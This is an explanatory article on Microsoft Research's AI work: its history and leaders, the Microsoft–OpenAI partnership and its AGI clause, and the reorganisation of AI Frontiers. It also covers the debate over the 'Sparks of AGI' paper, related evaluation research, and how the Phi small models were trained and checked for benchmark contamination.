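# Microsoft Research and its work on frontier AI capabilities and risk

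## What is Microsoft Research, and how is it tied to OpenAI and Microsoft AI?

Microsoft Research (MSR) is Microsoft's research organisation. The computer scientist Rick Rashid set it up in 1991 with Bill Gates and Nathan Myhrvold, and it now employs more than a thousand people in labs across North America, Europe and Asia. Much of its work, in fields such as cryptography, economics and quantum computing, has little to do with building more capable AI. But since 2019 Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the partnership gave some MSR scientists access to GPT-4 before its public release. MSR has also trained its own small models and studied how AI systems fail. Microsoft AI (MAI), a separate division led by Mustafa Suleyman, builds Microsoft's own large models. In September 2026 MAI took over AI Frontiers, the MSR lab for language models and agents.

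A language model is a program that learns to predict the next piece of text and can then answer questions and carry out tasks. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. Post-training is the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant and shapes what it refuses. Some of the training text may be synthetic data, which is text that another model wrote. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A benchmark score can mislead if the training data included the test questions or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. An agent is a model that takes actions over many steps, such as using a browser or negotiating a price. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad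 abilities at or above human level. Microsoft and OpenAI wrote AGI into their contracts, although there is no agreed test for it.

### Labs and leaders

MSR has always tried to be something like a university department inside a company. Ten years after it was founded, Microsoft (2001) described its aim as keeping researchers' academic freedom while getting their ideas into products. Two decades later, as a sponsor of the programming languages conference PLDI, MSR still promised scientists the freedom to "pursue and publish curiosity-driven research". This is recruiting language, but MSR's output fits it. MSR researchers published ResNet, a 2015 design whose shortcut connections made very deep image-recognition networks trainable. Microsoft researchers also produced LoRA, a way to adapt a large model by training only a small set of added parameters. Leonardo de Moura was working at MSR when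 he began Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check line by line.

The first lab was at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, near Seattle. Cambridge in England followed in 1997 and Beijing in 1998, and later Bangalore, New England, New York, Montreal and, in 2024, Tokyo. By 2011 Microsoft counted 12 facilities and more than 850 researchers in over 60 fields. It closed its Silicon Valley lab in 2014. MSR now also has groups built around a goal rather than a city, which Microsoft Research's *We advance science and technology to benefit humanity* calls "mission-oriented organizations". AI Frontiers was one of these.

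Rashid ran MSR until 2013, when he was succeeded by Peter Lee, a former chair of the computer science department at Carnegie Mellon University. From 2015 Lee ran NExT, a group inside MSR for turning research into new technologies, together with Microsoft's healthcare work. In 2020 he took charge of a combined organisation that included the labs, NExT and healthcare. GeekWire, a Seattle technology site, says he began leading MSR in September 2022. The most likely explanation for the different dates is that he began leading the combined organisation in 2020 and became president in 2022.

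In March 2026 Lee handed MSR to Igor Tsyganskiy and became president of Microsoft Science, which covers the physical, biological and medical sciences. Lee said he wanted fewer management duties and more technical work. Tsyganskiy had been Microsoft's global chief information security officer since 2023 and, according to GeekWire, kept that job. On 1 October, Stiffler (2026) reported in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky* that Lee was leaving the company. Lee later told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft's departing science president plans to join Mercedes F1 team*, that he would advise the Mercedes F1 team on AI.

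### How Microsoft came to back OpenAI

Microsoft's senior researchers had doubts about OpenAI and were not the ones who pushed for it. Their doubts appear in an internal email thread from August 2017 to January 2018, which is an exhibit in Musk v. Altman. In that lawsuit, Elon Musk accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of abandoning the company's non-profit mission. Microsoft is also a defendant.

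The thread began with Altman's request for about $300 million worth of computing time at list prices, mostly at Microsoft's expense, for a system that could beat professional players at the video game Dota 2. In 2016 Microsoft had sold OpenAI $60 million worth of time on Azure, its cloud service, for $10 million, according to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026). Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, wrote that he had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and had seen no "immediate breakthrough in AGI". Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, had suggested to OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman that the two sides work on extending human intellect instead of beating humans. Horvitz wrote that the talk was friendly but that he sensed little interest. GeekWire found in the court files that he suspected the Dota project served Musk's wish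 to show why people should fear AI.

Others on the thread were thinking about business. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", GPUs being the chips on which AI models train. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, could not tell what the research was or how it would help Microsoft, though he granted that OpenAI was pushing AI harder than anyone at Microsoft or among its partners. What worried the cloud executive Jason Zander was that OpenAI would leave for Amazon, criticise Azure in public and then produce something important. (Sherwood News first attributed a quoted email of Zander's to Horvitz and later corrected the article.)

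Microsoft declined to fund OpenAI's Dota work, and OpenAI took it to Google. Microsoft's researchers look badly wrong in hindsight, but the proposal they saw was for a game-playing system. OpenAI did not publish its first GPT language model until June 2018.

By the summer of 2019, Scott had looked into the gap between Google and Microsoft in training models and told Nadella and Gates that he had become "very, very worried". Gates wanted Microsoft to build the capability itself. Nadella later testified that he and Scott drove the decision to invest in OpenAI because they thought its work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives. In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, with an option for a second billion, in return for exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a commercial licence to its technology. The deal also gave Microsoft what GeekWire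 describes as an effective veto over OpenAI's major decisions, which needed approval from limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85% of it. Microsoft followed with up to $2 billion more in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023.

MSR's most important return on this money was early access to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Herrera reports that Lee helped assess the model before its release and look for medical uses. Ece Kamar, then deputy director of the Redmond lab, also experimented with it before its release, according to her Microsoft Research profile. So did Sébastien Bubeck, first author on the 2023 paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". Outside scientists could not run the same tests at the time, but everyone at MSR who judged the model was judging the main product of a company in which Microsoft had invested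 billions.

### The AGI clause

At the start of the partnership in 2019, OpenAI said it would license "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Once AGI arrived, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse. This was intended to keep the most powerful system OpenAI might ever build out of an investor's hands, but it also meant that Microsoft's licence, which cost billions, could end at an unpredictable time.

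It also required a definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is hard to apply in a contract dispute. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites a December 2024 report in The Information about a more concrete test. According to that report, an undisclosed 2023 agreement said AGI would be reached only when OpenAI had systems that could earn the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Yet Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had sole power to decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. Neither account makes clear how the profit test limited that power.

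A new agreement in October 2025 removed most of the AGI clause's risk to Microsoft. According to OpenAI (2025), a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 whether or not AGI came first. The exclusivity of Microsoft's licence, OpenAI's revenue-share payments, and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods still depended on the panel, though that access would end in 2030 at the latest. After the accompanying restructuring, Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company, worth about $135 billion. OpenAI also committed to buying a further $250 billion of Azure services.

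Six months later the two companies changed the terms again. Under the amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both read that phrase as the end of the AGI clause. The inference is sound, since neither the licence to models and products nor the payments now depend on AGI, but the announcement never mentions AGI. It also does not address the right to research methods, the one remaining right that the October agreement had tied to the panel's verdict.

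### Microsoft AI and the end of AI Frontiers

The earlier contracts also barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the computing power it could use to train a model, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'*. Those limits were still in place when Suleyman joined in March 2024, with colleagues from his start-up Inflection, to run Microsoft's consumer AI products. The October 2025 agreement left Microsoft free to pursue AGI alone or with others, and nine days after it was announced Suleyman set up the MAI Superintelligence Team. Karén Simonyan, who also came from Inflection, became the team's chief scientist. Superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability, and Suleyman calls his version "humanist", meaning that it always serves people.

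The division has since moved further towards building models. In March 2026 Suleyman gave up the consumer products to concentrate on superintelligence, and MAI recruited Ali Farhadi and several of his colleagues, as GeekWire reported. Farhadi had previously led the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle non-profit known for fully open models. By August, when Foley (2026) interviewed him for *Microsoft 2.5*, he was leading the Superintelligence team and described its long-term mission as self-sufficiency. Microsoft now owns a large part of OpenAI, licenses its models and is building its own models to depend less on OpenAI's.

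John Langford, a machine-learning researcher who helped to organise AI Frontiers, explains in *The End of AI Frontiers* (Langford, 2026) why MSR created the lab. After ChatGPT appeared, he concluded that MSR's usual way of working, in which one person pursues one clever idea, could no longer compete. A lone researcher would arrive late and could not assemble comparison systems strong enough to convince anyone that the idea worked. Several colleagues agreed, and in October 2023 MSR opened AI Frontiers, with about 50 people in more than one city. Kamar, who also advised Aether, Microsoft's internal committee on AI ethics, became its director. Langford describes its management as "somewhere in the messy middle" between top-down direction and bottom-up choice, and says that a shortage of computing power often held the lab back.

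Much of the lab's work was on agents. It built AutoGen, a framework for getting several agents to work together, and Fara, a small model that operates a computer. It also worked on the Phi series of small language models. Langford's own group in New York worked on more basic questions, such as new training objectives and changes to the design of the network. The lab shared its code with the rest of MSR by default, including a complete system for training small models from scratch. Sharing this system was useful, since Langford knew of at least four separate attempts at Microsoft to build one.

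In early September 2026, Microsoft moved the lab to MAI. The company's public explanation is a short notice dated 14 September on the lab's page, Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers*. Microsoft calls MAI "a natural fit" there, given the division's focus on humanist superintelligence, and promises that the lab will pursue the same research at MAI.

Langford's account, published on 6 November, is very different. He accepts that merging two AI groups can make sense on paper, and that each was ahead of the other in places. But he writes that the former Inflection leaders at MAI believe in "scaling, and aggressively not research", meaning that they expect better models to come from more size and data, and have little use for new methods. He says that nobody there seriously considered his innovations, that there was plenty of evidence MAI did not want the group, and that Microsoft moved the lab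 without its consent. He found places for his team as best he could and left the company. He adds that the lab's other founding leaders seem "to have come to a similar conclusion", but does not name any of them.

Langford concedes that larger models predict better, and that a business can forecast the return on scale far more easily than the return on research. His counter-example is the Full Bandwidth Transformer, a network design that feeds some of a model's internal results back into it. He cites experiments at the Chinese company ByteDance which suggest that a variant of the design might match a model twice its size. The industry spends so much on training and running models that a saving on that scale would pay for a great deal of research. Langford is not a neutral judge of the design, since he co-wrote the paper on it, as EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization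 Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026) points out. That paper also reports a smaller gain, with its one-billion-parameter models roughly matching standard ones trained on about 50% more tokens.

There is some evidence against Langford's picture of MAI. The division had hired Farhadi's group only months before, and GeekWire highlights training efficiency as one of that group's strengths. Langford says the leadership does not value that kind of research. Microsoft's own statement of its plans, *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, also mentions "research breakthroughs". Neither is much evidence of how MAI treated the people from AI Frontiers once they arrived, and Langford is the only insider who has written publicly about that. Microsoft does not appear to have answered him. The EconoTimes article of 15 November counters his criticism only with the September notice, which predates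 the criticism. The article also says that the lab's page still listed Kamar as director.

Langford considered going back to MSR. He decided against it partly because he doubted that research there could still reach Microsoft's products, and partly because he thought MSR had broken its basic bargain with its scientists, "do good work and good things happen". In his view, AI Frontiers had done good work and MSR's leaders had let it go anyway.

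## Did GPT-4 show "sparks" of general intelligence?

MSR's best-known paper on language models appeared in March 2023, seven months before AI Frontiers opened. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) described months of experiments with an early version of GPT-4 and called the model an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. The 14 authors included Kamar, Horvitz and Lee. No other large technology company had published so bold a claim, according to a New York Times report that ran in Khaleej Times as *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*.

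On a Microsoft Research podcast that month, Bubeck accepted a distinction between general intelligence in lower case and AGI in capitals. He thought GPT-4 had general intelligence because it could discuss almost any topic, reason about it and use tools. But he did not consider it AGI, because it retained nothing between sessions and could not easily learn a new concept without retraining. With memory and the ability to learn, he thought, it would qualify. He did not think it needed a body, and he did not expect an intelligent system to cope with every environment or always choose the best action, since people do neither.

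The paper took its definition of intelligence from a statement that the psychologist Linda Gottfredson drafted and published in The Wall Street Journal in 1994. The statement describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, abstract thought, grasping complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. The choice was awkward because Gottfredson wrote the statement to defend *The Bell Curve*, a book whose claims about race and IQ mainstream scientists now reject, and only 52 of the 131 researchers she approached signed it. The definition was also a problem for the paper's argument because it includes planning and learning from experience, and Bubeck himself said GPT-4 was bad at both.

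### Unicorns, job interviews and sums

Bubeck thought that standard benchmarks could not settle the matter. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so any published test might be in it. His example was BIG-bench, a collection of tests in which Google had hidden a code so that people could tell whether a model had trained on them. GPT-4 could produce the code. He also thought the existing tests were too easy, including the medical licensing and bar exams. Open-ended work has no answer key, so if a model writes a film review unlike the one in the dataset, the model's may be better.

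So the team made up tasks that it thought nobody had posted online, and then asked follow-up questions. In the most famous one, Bubeck, whose three-year-old daughter loved unicorns, asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams in mathematical documents. The drawing was crude, but it had a recognisable horn, legs and tail. Bubeck was "pretty sure" that there were no TikZ unicorns on the internet for GPT-4 to copy. His team then deleted the lines of code that drew the horn and asked GPT-4 to turn the drawing back into a unicorn, which it did. This result was more informative than the first, because even a model that had memorised a drawing would have to work out from a list of shapes and coordinates which part was missing and where it belonged.

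Other tasks combined fields that rarely go together. GPT-4 wrote a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and a letter from Gandhi to his wife supporting an electron's campaign for US president. When asked to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, it proposed spreading the eggs over the book in three rows and laying the laptop on top.

GPT-4 passed mock programming interviews for engineering jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta, and on the Amazon one it beat every human user of the interview website. Bubeck warned against concluding that Amazon could hire it. Interviews are designed for people, so they don't test whether a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow. Interview questions also circulate online, so GPT-4 may have seen them in training, which was Bubeck's objection to benchmarks. The paper's better test used problems that LeetCode, a site for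 practising programming, had posted after GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4 did about as well as human users on these. That is impressive for a general-purpose model, but it falls short of Bubeck's remark on the podcast that GPT-4 was "absolutely superhuman at coding".

The clearest failure was in arithmetic. Take 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, which equals 588, and ask which single digit to change to reach a different total. Raising the 3 to a 4 adds 7, for example, while raising 27 to 28 adds 21, so the solver has to try the options before choosing one. GPT-4 produces its answer one token at a time, and it would name a digit more or less at random and then justify the choice. Bubeck explained that GPT-4 predicted its next words from text that now included the mistake, so it made further mistakes consistent with it. The paper has a section on such planning failures, in writing as well as arithmetic,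 and attributes them to next-word prediction.

### What outsiders could not check

Outside experts could not verify the results because Bubeck's team had tested a different version of GPT-4 from the one OpenAI released. OpenAI had not yet trained the tested version to avoid hate speech and misinformation, and Microsoft said the public version was less powerful. Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, called the paper an example of companies "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches". He pointed out that Bubeck's team had admitted in the introduction that their approach was subjective and informal and might not meet the standards of scientific evaluation. Bubeck and Lee said they had been unsure how to describe what they saw, and had settled on "Sparks of AGI" because it might capture other researchers' imagination.

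Gary Marcus, a scientist and persistent critic of large language models, objected most to the secrecy. He called the paper a press release "masquerading as science" and wrote that nobody could seriously test its central claim without the training data. The computer scientist Ernie Davis had told him that OpenAI was also adding users' experiments to the training data, so a test might stop being new once somebody had tried it. Bubeck also worried about contamination and invented new tasks to avoid it. But readers couldn't check whether those tasks were new without seeing the training data, so they had to take it on trust. The horn test is less vulnerable to this problem than the original drawing, because it depends less on there being no TikZ unicorns on the internet.

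Another problem is that a single success proves a model can do something at least once, which is enough for some questions, but does not give a success rate. A claim of general ability implies some reliability. Kamar acknowledged that GPT-4's abilities were "not always consistent". Bubeck said that it could solve Olympiad-level mathematics problems and still make mistakes when adding two numbers. When the team asked where the McDonald's was at Seattle's airport, GPT-4 gave the wrong gate. Readers of the paper knew that GPT-4 both succeeded and failed, but for most of the improvised tasks they could not tell how often.

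Microsoft's investment in OpenAI matters more than usual here because nobody else can repeat the work. The investment does not make the paper's observations false, and the paper reports failures that a pure sales pitch would have left out. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, gave what seems the fairest short verdict in Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), saying that the paper "shows some interesting phenomena and then makes some really over-the-top claims".

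### Embers of Autoregression

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that anyone should compare AI with people at all, as if they were contestants in a game show. A group at Princeton ran experiments based on a similar doubt. Their paper, *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), argued that tests designed for people will reveal the abilities that models share with people but miss the weaknesses that only models have. It proposed starting instead from what developers train a model to do, which is autoregression, or predicting the next word from the words before it. A model trained this way should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even when the problem has nothing to do with likelihood.

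The main example from McCoy's group was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here" becomes "Fgnl urer". Decoding it means counting back 13 places for each letter, whatever the message says. The group took 100 ordinary sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made a second set by swapping in improbable words, which turned that sentence into one about dogs climbing a jungle, and a third by shuffling the words of the second. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the high-probability sentences and 13% of the low-probability ones.

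McCoy and colleagues explain the gap with Bayes' rule. The best answer is the output that maximises P(output | input), the probability of that output given the input. This is equivalent to maximising

P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how likely the answer is as a piece of text. If a system has fully mastered the cipher, the first factor is zero for every sentence except the right one, so the second has no effect. If its grasp of the cipher is slightly off, several candidates remain possible, and the system tends to choose the more natural sentence. GPT-4's errors resemble this pattern. When given a coded sentence about something that "was not exactly planned from the beginning", it replied, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

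That message used a shift of 12, which is far rarer online than 13, and the rarity of a task also affected GPT-4's accuracy. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. When the group asked it to multiply by 7/5 and add 31 instead, it answered 457.6, but the correct result is 490.2. GPT-4 reads tokens and may not know which letters are in them, which could also explain the cipher errors, so the group gave it a spelling test of 1,000 words. It got 99.9% right.

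McCoy's group claimed only that some cases are harder for language models than others, and their experiments do not show that GPT-4 lacked intelligence. They used plain prompts, although they knew that asking for step-by-step work often raises accuracy. They also acknowledged that *Sparks* had discussed the limits of next-word prediction. But the experiments do weaken the method of arguing from striking examples. If a person decodes one message, we can assume that they understand the cipher and could decode any other. GPT-4 could decode one sentence and fail on the next, so a single success was much weaker evidence of its ability than it would be of a person's.

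Newer models narrowed the gap but did not close it. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason in steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran some of the same tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, by which time Shunyu Yao had joined OpenAI. On the cipher, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Rare versions of a task were almost no longer a problem. When forming acronyms, o1 scored 99.9% with the second letters of words and 100% with the first letters, though it used far more tokens on the second-letter version. When the group made the sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 again had more trouble with reverse alphabetical order than with alphabetical order. These results are for a model now more than two years old. McCoy and colleagues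 also suggested letting models run computer code, so that they would not need to decode a cipher by prediction.

### How MSR's own tests changed

MSR's later work on evaluation differs greatly from *Sparks*. *Eureka* (2024) introduced an open framework that other researchers could rerun, and used it to compare 12 leading models on language and vision tasks. It included tests that the best models still failed and tests of basic abilities that other benchmarks overlooked. It also reported results by type of problem instead of ranking models by a single score, because two models with the same average can fail on different types of problem. This answered the complaints about rates and repeatability. However, *Eureka* returned to using benchmarks, and an open framework can't reveal what is in a company's secret training data.

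The 2025 follow-up, *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, studied reasoning models like o1. Inference-time scaling means using more computing power on each answer, usually by letting the model write out more steps. Most of the evidence that this works came from mathematics, so the researchers tested nine models on a wider range of tasks. Every kind of task could benefit from step-by-step work, but some benefited much more than others, so a large improvement in mathematics did not necessarily mean an equally large one elsewhere. The gains also shrank as the problems got harder.

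Neither project addressed what a test score measures. Hanna Wallach of MSR and her co-authors did, first in Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, and then at greater length in Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), *Position*. Social scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly and that people define differently, and Wallach's group thinks AI researchers should borrow their methods. In the group's four-level framework, researchers start from a broad background concept, such as reasoning, then define exactly what they mean by it, build an instrument to measure that, and obtain the measurements. Wallach and colleagues complain that people in machine learning tend to jump from the broad concept straight to the instrument.

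*Sparks* is a good example of the jump. It went from a broad concept, the 1994 definition, to instruments such as the unicorn without specifying what a drawing would have to show to count as evidence of abstract thought, or what result would have counted against it. Two readers could look at the same unicorn and disagree with no way to settle the matter. Wallach's group wants this step between concept and instrument stated openly, partly so that people outside machine learning can argue about it. The drawback is that a definition precise enough to test may leave out what people cared about in the first place. Bubeck would probably raise this objection. In a 2025 debate that the Computer History Museum describes in *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), he maintained that benchmarks do not show understanding and that one can judge it only by probing a system in conversation. His opponent, the linguist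 Emily Bender, answered that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, including open data.

### A good forecast on thin evidence

Bubeck moved to OpenAI in 2024. That December he debated McCoy at the Simons Institute, a centre for the theory of computing in Berkeley. According to the institute's *Debate* (2024), Bubeck argued for the motion that current methods of scaling language models could yield the new proof techniques needed for major open conjectures, and McCoy argued against it. In June 2025, RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) warned that experts might struggle to agree on what counts as a discovery by an AI. Two months later, Bubeck announced that GPT-5 Pro had improved on a bound in a published paper on convex optimisation, as the AI company Apolo recounts on its blog.

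Bubeck had said on the 2023 podcast that proving theorems beyond human reach would be the unambiguous demonstration of intelligence. GPT-4 could not do this, but he thought it plausible that a later model would. He imagined one proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with a proof that Lean could check. The GPT-5 Pro result was a small step in that direction. Bubeck saw where the technology was going before most of his critics did, and Marcus's view that GPT-4 had little to do with AGI looks much weaker than it did in 2023.

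But the evidence in *Sparks* was not enough to establish this at the time. GPT-4 would have drawn the same unicorn if progress had stopped the following year. Progress also came partly from changes that GPT-4 lacked, such as training models to reason before they answer. Bubeck deserves some credit too, since he had said that next-word prediction might be enough for training, but that to plan and correct itself, a model would need something more when generating text.

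Whether GPT-4 had general intelligence depends on the definition. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) cites a 2025 definition by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that requires an AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 did not meet that standard because, unlike such an adult, it could not remember the previous day's conversation or work out which digit to change in a sum.

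## Why did the small Phi models score so well, and were the scores sound?

After *Sparks*, Bubeck and several MSR colleagues studied how small a model could be and still do useful work. AI companies had improved their models mostly by making them larger and training them on more text. The MSR group thought that better text could make up for much of the difference in size. Its Phi models, which began to appear in 2023, matched models several times larger on many benchmarks. Part of that advantage was real, but the early Phi models were also unusually good at the kinds of problem on the tests and less good at unpublished problems.

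### Stories for three-year-olds

Eldan and Li (2023) ran an early test of the idea in *TinyStories*. Models with about 125 million parameters, such as the smallest GPT-2, could rarely write more than a few consistent words. English may have been too hard for such small networks, or they may have struggled because they were learning the contents of the internet at the same time. To find out, Eldan and Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a three-year-old would know. Language models repeat themselves when they write thousands of stories, so each request included a random verb, noun and adjective from a list of about 1,500 words.

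A model with 28 million parameters learned to write fluent stories from this text. In one test, models had to continue a story in which Jane tastes Tom's soup and makes a face. In the small model's version, the soup is bitter, and Tom apologises and finds her some bread and cheese. In the version by GPT2-XL, which is about 50 times larger, Tom says, "Your soup has to be fresh like your daughter."

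Model size still mattered in another test, in which Lily asks her mother for a dog, her mother says no, and the model has to say what Lily asks for instead. A model with 2.5 million parameters had her ask for a dog again, while one with 33 million had her ask her dad for a cat. TinyStories showed that a very small model can write coherent English if it has little else to learn, but not how much else it could learn.

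### The phi-1 recipe

Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, applied the idea to programming. They started with about 35 billion tokens of Python code from public repositories and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Much of it would teach a beginner little because it consisted of settings, depended on other files, or had no explanation.

GPT-4 rated about 100,000 code samples for their educational value to a student learning basic coding. The group trained a simple classifier to predict these ratings and used it to filter the rest, which left about 6 billion tokens. GPT-3.5 then wrote just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks on varied topics for varied readers, and about 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions. The group trained phi-1, a small model with 1.3 billion parameters, on about eight passes through the filtered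 code and textbooks, and then on the exercises. All of this training took about four days on eight GPUs.

On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short problems in which a model writes a Python function from a description, phi-1 got 50.6% right. StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, got 33.6%, or 40.8% with a more helpful prompt. GPT-4 got 67%.

The group also measured what each part of the training data contributed. In models with 350 million parameters, filtering the code raised the HumanEval score from about 12% to 18%, and adding the textbooks raised it to 20%. Adding the exercises had a much larger effect, raising phi-1's score from 29% to 51%. The exercises had the same form as the HumanEval problems, each describing a function for the model to complete.

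A sequel, *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), applied the same approach to common sense and general language. Its model, phi-1.5, was the same size as phi-1 and did about as well as Meta's Llama 2 7B on nearly all the benchmarks. A version trained only on filtered web text beat other models of its size, so careful data selection helped even without synthetic textbooks.

### Phi-4 and pivotal tokens

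By December 2024 the Phi models were no longer trained on a small amount of text. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 14 billion parameters that processed about 10 trillion tokens in training, roughly 200 times as many as phi-1. Synthetic text made up 40% of these tokens, and web pages rewritten by a model made up another 15%.

Abdin and colleagues argue that synthetic text can be easier to learn from than human writing. A person's solution to a maths problem may begin with the answer, which a model reading from left to right can't yet work out, whereas a model's solution usually reaches the answer step by step. But synthetic text was a poor source of facts. A test model trained on it alone scored 14.8 points lower on a trivia benchmark than the comparable Phi-3 model, so the group kept some ordinary web text.

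Phi-4's main novelty in post-training was pivotal token search. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses to make the better ones more likely. When DPO compares whole responses, a correct solution may include a bad choice from which the model happened to recover, and DPO will reinforce that choice too. Abdin's group therefore looked for the individual tokens on which success depended.

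To measure the effect of a token, they stopped a solution just after it, had the model finish the solution many times and counted how often the final answer was correct. This gives an estimate of p(success | t₁, …, tᵢ), the probability of success given the first i tokens. The effect of token i is then

p(success | t₁, …, tᵢ) − p(success | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

Testing every token this way would take a lot of compute, so the search compares the probabilities at the two ends of a stretch of text and splits the stretch only if they differ by more than a chosen threshold.

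As an example with invented numbers, suppose a solution has eight tokens and the threshold is 20 percentage points. The chance of a correct answer is 40% at the start, 42% after the fourth token and 85% after the eighth. The first half made little difference, so the search drops it and splits the second half. The chance is 43% after the sixth token, so the fifth and sixth made little difference either. After the seventh it is 83%, a rise of 40 points, so the seventh token is pivotal.

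Suppose this token is "cross", the start of "cross-multiply", and the model succeeds only 20% of the time when it writes "multiply" instead. The training example consists of the question and the first six tokens, with "cross" as the preferred next token and "multiply" as the rejected one.

Both continuations could lead to valid algebra. Abdin and colleagues give a real example in which the model did better by cross-multiplying than by multiplying both sides by each denominator separately. Pivotal tokens are often not mistakes, so the training largely steers the model towards methods it can carry out reliably. The training needs problems whose answers a program can check, and the search can miss a pivotal token if a rise and a fall in the chance of success cancel out within the same stretch of text.

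The pivotal-token stage modestly raised Phi-4's scores, from 52.4% to 56.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 77.6% to 80.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The Phi-3 model of the same size had scored 31.2% on GPQA and 44.6% on MATH, so most of the improvement between the two generations had other causes.

In 2025 Microsoft added reasoning models to the family. According to Microsoft Research's *News & features*, Phi-4-reasoning learned from reasoning demonstrations by OpenAI's o3-mini. VentureBeat reported that Microsoft then trained a "plus" version with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, on only about 6,400 maths problems. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Unveils Phi-4-Reasoning Small Language Models to Rival OpenAI’s o3-Mini* described the best of the new models as comparable to o3-mini on "at least one benchmark", which is a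 weak claim.

The newest Phi model appears to be Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, from March 2026. It combines Phi-4-reasoning with an existing image-processing model so it can read material such as scientific charts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft open-sources multimodal reasoning model with 15B parameters* (2026). VentureBeat reported that the model was trained on about 200 billion tokens, a fifth of what competing models used.

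### Had the models seen the tests?

Gunasekar's group expected people to suspect contamination and looked for it in several ways. It searched for 13-word sequences that appeared in both the exercises and HumanEval, and found four, all harmless. It then removed every exercise that resembled a HumanEval problem and retrained the model. Even with 354,000 of the 880,000 exercises removed, phi-1 scored 45.1%, against 41.5% for StarCoder with the helpful prompt. Near-copies of the test problems therefore can't explain all of phi-1's success.

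Phi-1's entire lead over StarCoder came from HumanEval problems that resembled its training exercises. By the strictest measure of similarity, 71 of the 164 problems had a close match among the exercises. Phi-1 solved 82% of these and StarCoder 58%. On the other 93, phi-1 scored 27% and StarCoder 29%. When the group removed the close matches and retrained the model, it still solved 75% of the 71, so it was not simply repeating memorised answers. More likely, the exercises had given it a lot of practice at the kinds of problem common in HumanEval.

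A separate team that had not seen the exercises also wrote 50 unusual new problems, and GPT-4 graded the models' solutions. Phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%. Gunasekar and colleagues call phi-1's score "significantly higher", but a one-point lead on 50 problems means almost nothing. They also say, wrongly, that the models ranked the same as on HumanEval. The 350-million-parameter version of phi-1 beat StarCoder by 11 points on HumanEval but trailed it by 6 here. Still, phi-1 matched a model 12 times its size, which is good evidence for the original idea.

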